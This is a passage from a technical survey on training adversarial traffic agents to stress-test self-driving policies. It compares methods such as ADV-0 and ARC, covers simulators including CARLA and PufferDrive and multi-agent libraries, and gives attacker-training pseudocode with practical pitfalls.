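The program generates several candidate paths and estimates how harmful each would have been against the tested car's recent runs. It favours the most harmful paths and trains the path generator to prefer them. It then updates the driving policy against the chosen attacks and repeats the process. The estimates don't account for how the car would react, but 80% of the time they matched full simulation on which of two attacks was worse.

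ADV-0 trains drivers in MetaDrive on scenes from Waymo recordings. The table shows crash rates in recorded traffic and average crash rates across five kinds of test: recorded traffic and attacks by ADV-0, CAT, SAGE and a rule-based attacker.

| Trained against | Recorded traffic | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 32.0% |
| Rule-based attacker | 20.1% | 28.7% |
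| CAT | 18.3% | 27.9% |
| ADV-0 with a fixed path generator | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 24.0% |

Each figure averages 30 training runs (six learning algorithms with five random seeds each), so differences of about two points are probably not due to chance. Moving from CAT to ADV-0 with a fixed generator lowers the average crash rate by 2.1 points. This is the closest comparison here to a test of the reward, because CAT selects paths by their probability of collision, while ADV-0 selects them by how much they reduce the driver's total reward. All these drivers still perform poorly, since even the best crashes in about one in six recorded scenes.

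One theorem behind ADV-0 states that training converges to a unique equilibrium if each side finds its exact best response. Neural networks do not find exact best responses, so the theory supports ADV-0 less strongly than it seems to. The equilibrium theorem for asymmetric self-play has the same limitation.

Another theorem puts a lower bound on the driver's reward in real traffic. The bound is its reward against the attacker minus

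(γ · V_max · √2 / (1 − γ)) · √KL

where V_max is the highest value a situation can have. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the subtracted amount exceeds V_max as soon as KL exceeds about 0.00005. Any attacker that differs noticeably from normal traffic makes the bound meaningless in practice. The theorem also relies on real traffic being close to the traffic model.

### When an attack leaves nothing to learn

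Even in ADV-0, drivers did worse when the attacker always selected the most harmful path, probably because the attacks overwhelmed them early in training. The early collapses that Ma and colleagues reported fit this pattern. Very weak selection also failed, because the attacks then resembled random variation.

In June 2026, Mei and colleagues, two of whom also worked on ADV-0, offered an explanation based on how reinforcement learning works. If a crash is unavoidable, the driver receives the same large penalty whatever it does. Suppose the reward is −10 for a crash and 0 otherwise. If the driver crashes whether it brakes or holds its speed, the training program learns to expect −10, so both actions have an advantage of zero and neither becomes more likely. If braking would have avoided the crash and the driver tries both actions equally often, the expected reward is −5. Braking then has an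 advantage of +5 and holding speed has one of −5, so the driver learns to brake.

A driving policy can still learn from an unavoidable attack, because its earlier actions matter. If the car had been driving very slowly, or had not set off, it might never have met the attacker. Mei and colleagues therefore warn that such attacks make drivers overly conservative. In the asymmetric self-play experiments, students trained without the solvability requirement crashed less in dangerous scenes but more in ordinary traffic, which fits this warning. The students did learn from unsolvable attacks, but much of what they learned was to be cautious everywhere.

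Mei and colleagues keep the zero-sum objective and restrict the attacker to scenarios φ that satisfy

max over all policies π of J(π, φ) ≥ δ

where δ is a minimum safe reward. Whether a scenario passes does not depend on the driver in training, so this is a hard limit of the kind that leaves a game zero-sum. The guarantee then covers only solvable scenarios. In practice the rule-based expert described earlier stands in for "all policies". If the expert survives none of the candidate paths, the program favours those that let it get further along its route.

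Solvable scenarios can still be too easy, so Mei and colleagues predict how likely the current driver is to succeed in each one without simulating it in full. They record the driver's actions in a fixed set of standard situations, which they call its *behavioural fingerprint*, and combine this with the driver's choices at key moments of the scenario. They then train more often on scenarios with a low predicted chance of success.

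They report up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the methods they compared against, with fewer collisions and more completed routes in both normal and adversarial traffic. Because the system changes both the scenarios and the order in which the driver meets them, the reduction in training steps can't be attributed to either change alone. The results are consistent with Stoler and colleagues' finding that harder scenarios do not necessarily train better drivers.

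### Whether the lesson carries over to new attackers

A driving policy that beats the attacker it trained against may only have learned to handle that attacker. Doreste and colleagues' retrained cars stopped crashing, but they were tested against the attacker they had trained with. A more informative test is to freeze the improved policy and train a new attacker against it, as Ma and colleagues did with disturbances.

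*ARC* (2021) applies this test to a driver that has to avoid collisions with a competing agent. The driver first learns by imitation, and at that stage it is easy to defeat. Further training against the adversary teaches it to avoid those collisions and makes it significantly more robust to new adversaries trained against the finished policy.

*ARC* also addresses the excess caution that often follows adversarial training by adding a *distillation* term, which penalises the driver for departing from what its original version would have done. With this term, the driver performed as well as before in the situations it had originally trained on. The term doesn't change the attacker's reward, so a developer could combine it with a zero-sum or a general-sum game. However, it can only preserve the original driver's behaviour, including any faults that no attacker has yet exposed.

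## Simulators and multi-agent libraries

A developer who repairs a driving policy should test it against a newly trained attacker, so each repair requires another round of training. The simulator largely determines how long a round takes. It also limits the choice of reward, since a rule that assigns fault needs information about lanes and crashes that some simulators don't provide.

### What an attacker experiment needs

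The simulator has to let separate policies control at least two vehicles, and at each step it has to wait until every policy has chosen an action. After a crash, it has to identify both objects involved, because the attacker's reward may depend on whether the tested car hit the attacker or a rock.

A reset must also restore the situation exactly. FailMaker-AdvRL re-runs a failed episode with some of the attackers removed, and CARS re-runs a crash scenario with a reference driver in place of the tested policy. Both methods give wrong results if the second run differs from the first for any other reason.

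The last requirement is speed, because an attacker may need millions of steps of practice.

### How CARLA runs several cars

CARLA consists of a server that simulates the world and one or more clients, usually Python programs, that send it commands and read the results (CARLA, *Foundations*). Since version 0.9.0, released in July 2018, a client has been able to control every vehicle (CARLA, list of releases).

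By default, the server doesn't wait for its clients. If the attacker's neural network takes an extra tenth of a second to choose an action, the traffic keeps moving, so the result depends on how busy the computer is. In *synchronous mode*, the server waits for a message called a tick before it simulates the next step. Only one client should send ticks, because the server doesn't distinguish between ticks from different clients. If the tested car's program and the attacker's program both send one after each decision, the simulation advances two steps instead of one.

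Camera images usually arrive a couple of frames late. With steps of 0.05 seconds, a car moving at 20 m/s covers 2 m in two frames. The program therefore has to wait for the current step's image, or the tested policy will react to an outdated view.

To detect crashes in CARLA, an engineer attaches a collision sensor to each car. CARLA's *Sensors reference* lists the contents of each report: the frame number, the car that carries the sensor, the object it hit and the strength of the impact. The sensor detects collisions with buildings and bushes as well as vehicles. It produces one report per frame for each object, so at 20 frames per second, two cars that stay in contact for a second can produce 20 reports each. If an attacker is rewarded for every report, as Sharif and Marijan's may have been, it can earn more by continuing to push the other car.

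CARLA's collision sensor doesn't assign fault, but its RSS sensor and its detector for crossed lane markings could each supply part of a fault check. The lane detector relies on the map file, which doesn't always match the visible road, so it may report a marking that no camera could see.

### Background traffic in CARLA

A module called the traffic manager drives the background cars. According to CARLA's *Traffic Manager*, these cars have no destination and choose a direction at random at each junction. By default they drive at 70% of the speed limit. They check whether their path ahead overlaps with another road user's and brake if necessary.

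The background cars do not follow traffic law at junctions. Without signals, they go in order of arrival, and a car on a roundabout may give way to one trying to enter. A fault rule based on real right of way would therefore sometimes blame a background car for behaviour built into the simulator. A driving policy trained in this traffic may also learn to expect other cars to give way even when those cars have priority.

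The traffic manager can also run an autopilot car in the attacker's place, a control that Sharif and Marijan's junction experiment lacked. CARLA's documentation shows how to set up a more dangerous car that ignores every traffic light, leaves no safety distance and drives 20% above the speed limit. Training an attacker is useful only if the attacker causes more at-fault crashes than this car does.

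An optional setting saves computing time by switching off most of the physics for autopilot cars that are more than a set distance (50 m by default) from any vehicle tagged "hero". These cars move by teleporting. Tagging the attacker as well as the tested car lets both meet background cars with normal physics.

CARLA's *ScenarioRunner* runs test scenarios that engineers write in advance in Python or in OpenSCENARIO, a standard file format. It suits a final evaluation better than training with a custom reward. In February 2024, users on GitHub reported that its collision test omitted collision details from the output file and that some scenarios could not run repeatedly. An engineer who needs to know who hit whom should therefore record the collision sensor's data directly.

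Another option is Scenic, a language for describing scenarios with random elements. One description can produce many versions of a scenario (CARLA, *release 0.10.0*, 2024), which helps stop an attacker from memorising a single starting position.

### Running the same crash twice

CARLA can repeat a run exactly, but several conditions have to hold. CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* gives these for the physics:

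- The client turns on synchronous mode and sets a fixed step length before it loads the world.
- It reloads the world before each repetition.
- It sends commands in a batch, because a busy server can occasionally lose single ones.

The traffic manager also has to run in synchronous mode, with the same random seed set again after every reload. Neural networks that choose actions at random need their own seeds. The simplest way to check reproducibility is to run one episode twice and compare every car's position at every step.

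Older versions of CARLA lack some repeatability features. CARLA introduced repeatable background traffic in version 0.9.11 (CARLA, *What better way to round off the year than with the release*, 2020) and announced repeatable physics in version 0.9.12 (corkyw10, *CARLA 0.9.12 Release*, 2021).

CARLA's recorder saves the positions of all road users and moves them through the same positions during playback, so nobody in the recording can drive differently. To put another driver in the tested car, an engineer has to restart the episode and resend the attacker's stored commands, as Zhang and colleagues do in asymmetric self-play.

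### Two current versions of CARLA

As of April 2026, CARLA's newest listed release was version 0.9.16, from September 2025. Version 0.10.0 came out earlier, in December 2024, despite its higher number. Version 0.9.16 uses Unreal Engine 4.26, while version 0.10.0 uses Unreal Engine 5.5.

The newer engine also replaces the PhysX physics system with Chaos, according to the changelog in *github carla-simulator/carla 0.10.0*. The same steering and braking commands may therefore produce slightly different movements, so a near miss in one version could be a crash in the other. Published results should state the version, and an attacker trained in one version should be retested in the other.

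CARLA 0.9.16 adds left-hand traffic, pedestrians in wheelchairs and a direct connection to the robotics software ROS 2 (MattRoweEAIF, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*, 2025). It also drops the old "egg" format for Python packages, so research code that loads CARLA from an egg will need changes.

### Lighter simulators

Much of the work on attackers uses simpler simulators. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) compares 19 driving simulators, including GPUDrive itself. The sensor column below mostly follows that comparison.

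| Simulator | Physics | Sensors | Background traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | full 3D vehicle physics | cameras, LiDAR, radar | reacts by rules |
| highway-env | simple motion on a flat road | none | reacts by rules |
| MetaDrive | 3D physics engine | cameras, LiDAR | replays recordings or reacts by rules |
| SMARTS | 3D physics engine | none listed | reacts by the rules of SUMO |
| Waymax | simple motion formulas | none | replays recordings or follows the Intelligent Driver Model |
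| GPUDrive | simple motion that depends on car length | LiDAR, human-like field of view | replays recordings or uses trained cars |
| PufferDrive | simple motion in two dimensions | none; policies receive lists of nearby objects | trained cars |

Kazemkhani and colleagues leave the multi-agent entry blank for CARLA and highway-env. Both simulators can still run attackers. A CARLA client can control every car, and Doreste and colleagues trained attackers in highway-env, as did STARS. The blank entries may mean only that neither simulator was built mainly for training several agents.

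Kazemkhani and colleagues point out that in many simulators built on recordings, a background car follows its recorded path and reacts only by slowing down when something gets in front of it. An attacker can stop such a car easily, but the car will never swerve or change lanes to get away. GPUDrive's trained cars can manoeuvre freely. The researchers describe them as extremely aggressive about reaching their goals and suggest using them to test other policies, so these cars could serve as another control.

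GPUDrive stores roads as sets of lines, so it does not properly represent lanes. This makes it difficult to reward a car for staying in its lane, and would also make most of the fault rules described earlier difficult to implement. For example, applying a lane-change rule like that of Zhang and colleagues requires knowing which car was already in the lane.

PufferDrive's default settings can affect whether a crash is avoidable. Sisask and colleagues list its strongest default braking as 4 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 50 m to stop, excluding reaction time. It would need about 26 m at 7.6 m/s², the braking rate of the Japanese reference driver in UN Regulation 157. So an attacker could earn a reward for a crash that a real car would easily have avoided. Sisask and colleagues also had to replace some of the default steering angles, which were so sharp that cars had trouble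 staying aligned with the road.

Some of these simulators are better maintained than others. Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues rebuilt GPUDrive as PufferDrive (*PufferDrive 2.0*, 2025), which is probably the better starting point for a new project. They released version 2.0 in December 2025 and plan a version 3.0 with overpasses and a wider set of rewards for law-abiding driving. MetaDrive is still in use, for example in the ADV-0 experiments of 2026. The Farama Foundation, a non-profit that maintains reinforcement learning software, hosts highway-env.

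SMARTS can take its background traffic from SUMO, which is still under active development. *Eclipse SUMO 1.26.0 Is Now Available!* (Banse, 2026) announces a January release that fixes bugs in lane changing and at roundabouts. For SMARTS itself and for Waymax, the date of the last change to the public code is a better sign of active development than recent citations, because researchers may keep using a simulator after its developers have stopped fixing it.

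AirSim uses the Unreal engine, as CARLA does, and was a reasonable choice for Wachi in 2019. Microsoft no longer develops it, so the main reason to install it today is to reproduce his experiment.

### What the speed figures count

Developers report speed in steps per second, but they define a step differently. GPUDrive and PufferDrive count *agent steps*, so one simulated step with 50 cars counts as 50. GPUDrive's peak figure includes parked cars. The table compares both simulators with Nocturne, an earlier simulator that runs on ordinary processors instead of graphics cards.

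| Simulator | What the figure counts | Agent steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nocturne | all road users, peak | 15,000 |
| GPUDrive | all road users, peak | 2,300,000 |
| GPUDrive | only road users that have to move | about 200,000 |
| Nocturne | training, on an RTX 4080 graphics card | 2,000 |
| GPUDrive | training, on an RTX 4080 | 50,000 |
| PufferDrive | training, on an RTX 4080 | 320,000 |

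Kazemkhani and colleagues report the first three figures, and Cornelisse and colleagues report the others. PufferDrive trains policies faster than GPUDrive, even though GPUDrive's peak speed is seven times PufferDrive's training speed. The training figures are more useful for planning an experiment because they include the time the neural networks take to choose actions and learn.

Even the reported training speeds for GPUDrive differ. Kazemkhani and colleagues give 200,000 to 500,000 steps per second, depending on the hardware and on how much of the road each car sees. Cornelisse and colleagues give 50,000 in their table and about 30,000 in their text. Anyone choosing between these simulators should time a short training run on their own computer.

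Training time depends on the number of steps needed as well as on speed. Cornelisse and colleagues report that the cars reached 80% of their goals after about 1.7 hours in GPUDrive and four minutes in PufferDrive. Multiplying these times by the training speeds gives roughly 306 million steps for GPUDrive and 77 million for PufferDrive. PufferDrive ran about six times as fast and needed about a quarter of the steps. It presumably needed fewer steps because of improvements to the learning algorithm.

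### Training in a light simulator, testing in CARLA

CARLA simulates suspension, tyres and camera images, whereas a light simulator mostly moves rectangles across a plane. If a CARLA server runs in real time with steps of 0.05 seconds, it completes 20 steps per second. At that speed, the 57,728 steps of Sharif and Marijan's first attackers would take 48 minutes, and the 20 million in their later benchmark would take more than 11 days. *Comfort by Construction* (2026) trains driving policies in PufferDrive for 2 billion steps, which takes under two hours at 300,000 steps per second but would take about three years at 20.

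This overstates the difference, because a fast computer can run CARLA above real-time speed and engineers can run several servers at once. They can also turn off rendering if no policy needs camera images. Software that drives from cameras needs those images, though, and they are the main reason to use CARLA. Sharif and Marijan chose it over MetaDrive partly for its more realistic images.

A common compromise is to find the attack in a lightweight simulator and then reproduce it in CARLA. The easiest way to reproduce it is to copy the attacker's path. The attacker then no longer reacts to the tested car, so, as with SAGE, an attack that misses doesn't show that the tested car drove well.

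Running the attacker's policy live avoids this problem. The policy usually needs only positions and speeds, which a CARLA client can read for every vehicle. Its actions still need translating into throttle, brake and steering commands, and a car in CARLA may respond more slowly than the simplified car did, so an attacker that relied on a half-metre gap may start hitting the tested car by accident.

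Using the same roads in both simulators removes another difference between them. PufferDrive can train cars on CARLA maps, and Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive* documentation includes a sample map. Whichever method an engineer chooses, they have to rerun the fault check on the CARLA version of the crash, because a crash that was the tested car's fault in the light simulator may have a different cause after the transfer.

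### Libraries for training several agents

A multi-agent library connects the simulator to a learning algorithm. *PettingZoo* defines a common Python interface for this. In its parallel form, the program passes in one action for each named agent and receives a separate observation and reward for each. It also receives two end signals per agent, one for when an event such as a crash ends the episode and one for when time runs out. Cars act simultaneously, so the parallel form suits them better than PettingZoo's other form, in which agents take turns.

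*MACAD-Gym*, which Praveen Palanisamy introduced in 2020, does the same job specifically for CARLA. It starts the server, places several cars and returns observations and rewards for each car. Palanisamy designed it for connected cars, which exchange information, but attackers need the same basic functions. One drawback is that it predates both repeatable traffic and repeatable physics in CARLA. An engineer should check that it runs with a recent version of CARLA before using it for new work. Writing a small PettingZoo wrapper for CARLA may be easier than updating it.

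*RLlib* supplies the learning algorithms. It is part of Ray, a system for spreading computation over many processors. The user assigns each agent to a policy and lists the policies that should learn, so an attacker can train while the tested policy stays fixed. RLlib's programming interface has changed considerably, so examples from the early CARLA papers rarely run without modification.

*PufferLib*, the library behind PufferDrive, is a faster alternative. K-Dense's *pufferlib skill*, a guide for AI coding assistants, describes two incompatible versions as of July 2026. The latest stable release, 3.0.0, works with PettingZoo environments. Version 4.0 is newer, but it was available only as source code and is designed mainly for environments written in C. Version 3.0.0 is therefore the better starting point for someone with a Python wrapper for CARLA.

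A single-agent library such as Stable Baselines3 is enough when there is one attacker and the tested policy is frozen. A multi-agent library is worth using when there are several attackers or the tested policy is also learning. It would also provide algorithms such as multi-agent PPO, which STARS uses.

### One attacker and one frozen policy in CARLA

The following pseudocode trains one attacker against a frozen policy. Each car has its own reward. The attacker receives A if the tested car causes a crash, and loses C if the attacker is in a crash that was not the tested car's fault.

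```
A = 1.0
C = 0.5
tested = load_policy("tested")
freeze(tested)
attacker = new_policy()

for episode in 1 .. N:
    reset_world(seed = episode)    # synchronous, 0.05 s steps
    obs = observe_both_cars()
    history = []

    for step in 1 .. 400:
        act_t = tested.choose(obs.tested)
        act_a = attacker.choose(obs.attacker)
        send_in_one_batch(act_t, act_a)
        tick()

        history.add(positions, speeds, lanes, commands)
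        crash = read_collision_sensors(current_frame)
        reward_t = driving_score(history, crash)
        reward_a = 0

        if crash:
            blame = fault_check(history, crash)
            if tested car is in crash and blame == tested car:
                reward_a = A
            else if attacker is in crash:
                reward_a = -C

        new_obs = observe_both_cars()
        timeout = (step == 400 and not crash)
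        log(reward_t, reward_a)
        attacker.store(obs.attacker, act_a, reward_a,
                       new_obs.attacker, crash, timeout)
        obs = new_obs
        if crash or timeout: end episode

    attacker.learn()
```

The program records the tested policy's reward but never uses it for learning. This reward shows whether the attacker also makes the drive slower or less comfortable.

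The fault check receives the whole history of the episode, so an attacker can't avoid blame for a cut-in by finishing its lane change before the crash. The check also has to cover crashes into fixed objects, which RSS leaves out. One simple rule is to blame the tested car unless another car made an improper manoeuvre in the few seconds before the crash.

| What happens | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|
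| The tested car runs into the attacker after a proper lane change | 1 |
| The tested car hits a rock while the attacker drives properly | 1 |
| The attacker swerves at the tested car, which hits a barrier | 0 |
| Nobody crashes within 20 seconds | 0 |
| The attacker rams the tested car | −0.5 |
| The attacker hits a wall | −0.5 |

With the fault check, the size of the penalty matters much less than in the first section's worked example. Let q now be the probability that a lure causes a crash that is the tested car's fault, and s the probability that it causes one for which the attacker loses C. The average reward is qA − sC for luring and −C for ramming, so luring is always better than ramming. Luring is also better than staying away if C/A is below q/s. With q = 0.2 and s = 0.02, any penalty below 10 times A works, however small.

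This assumes that the fault check is always right. Suppose it wrongly blames the tested car in 30% of rams. Without a penalty, the average reward is 0.3 for ramming and only 0.2 for luring, so the attacker learns to ram. With a penalty of C = 0.5, the average reward is 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05 for ramming and 0.19 for luring. The penalty therefore protects against errors in the fault check, in this example until the check is wrong in about 46% of rams.

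### Losing the attacker's last reward

In the pseudocode, the attacker gets a nonzero reward only on the last step of an episode, so the program must store that step before ending the episode. If it checks for a crash right after the tick and exits before storing the step, every stored reward is zero. The attacker then learns nothing, and the tested car appears safe.

Simulators that remove crashed cars make this mistake more likely. In the PufferDrive set-up of *Comfort by Construction*, a car disappears when it collides, leaves the road or reaches its goal. The tested car may therefore be gone one step later, so the fault check has to use a history saved earlier. The same problem occurs if a library ends the episode for each car separately. When the tested car hits a rock, its episode ends, but the attacker must still receive its reward.

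A crash and a timeout also need different end signals. No further rewards follow a crash. When time runs out, the attacker might still have succeeded a moment later, so the learning algorithm should estimate the rewards that would have followed. Treating a timeout as a real ending teaches the attacker that promising positions late in an episode are worthless.

### Adding the two rewards together

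Some multi-agent algorithms, such as the credit-assignment algorithm QMIX, are designed for teams and require one reward shared by all agents. If the tested car loses 1 for a crash and the attacker gains 1, the shared reward is their sum, 0, the same as if nothing had happened. If the attacker rams the car, the sum is −1.5. An attacker that learns from this sum has no incentive to cause the failures the engineer is looking for.

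Sharing a network can cause a similar problem. An engineer who adapts a program for ordinary self-play has to create a second policy for the attacker and train each policy only on its own car's experience. GPUDrive allows different rewards, but users have to write them in C++.

### A frozen policy that still changes

A multi-agent library may train every policy by default, including the driving policy under test. The attacker then faces a different opponent after each update, and the failures it finds may not occur in the software the developer plans to release.

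Switching off learning doesn't always keep the tested policy fixed. Many programs rescale a policy's observations using a running average, which keeps changing as new situations come in. If the attacker slows traffic down, the average speed falls, and the tested policy receives different numbers for the same situation. Some network layers also behave differently in training and evaluation. Freezing the averages and putting the network in evaluation mode prevents both problems. To check this, the engineer can feed the policy a fixed set of observations before and after the attacker trains and confirm that the outputs are identical.

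### Seeds and step lengths

The pseudocode gives each episode a different seed, which the program should save along with any crash so that the engineer can repeat the run. If every episode has the same seed, the attacker may learn a sequence of commands that works against only one arrangement of traffic. For the final test, the engineer needs seeds that the attacker did not encounter during training.

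Copying settings from a paper can also change the attacker's goal, without causing an error, if the simulator uses a different time step. The highway attacker of Zhang and colleagues has a discount factor of 0.9 with one-second steps. With CARLA steps of 0.05 seconds, the same factor reduces a reward one second away to 12% of its value, so later rewards would have almost no effect on what the attacker learns. To keep the original time horizon, the factor has to be the twentieth root of 0.9, or about 0.995. Per-step penalties also need adjusting. Over a 20-second episode, a penalty of 0.05 per step adds up to 1 with one-second steps, but to 20 with steps of 0.05 seconds.
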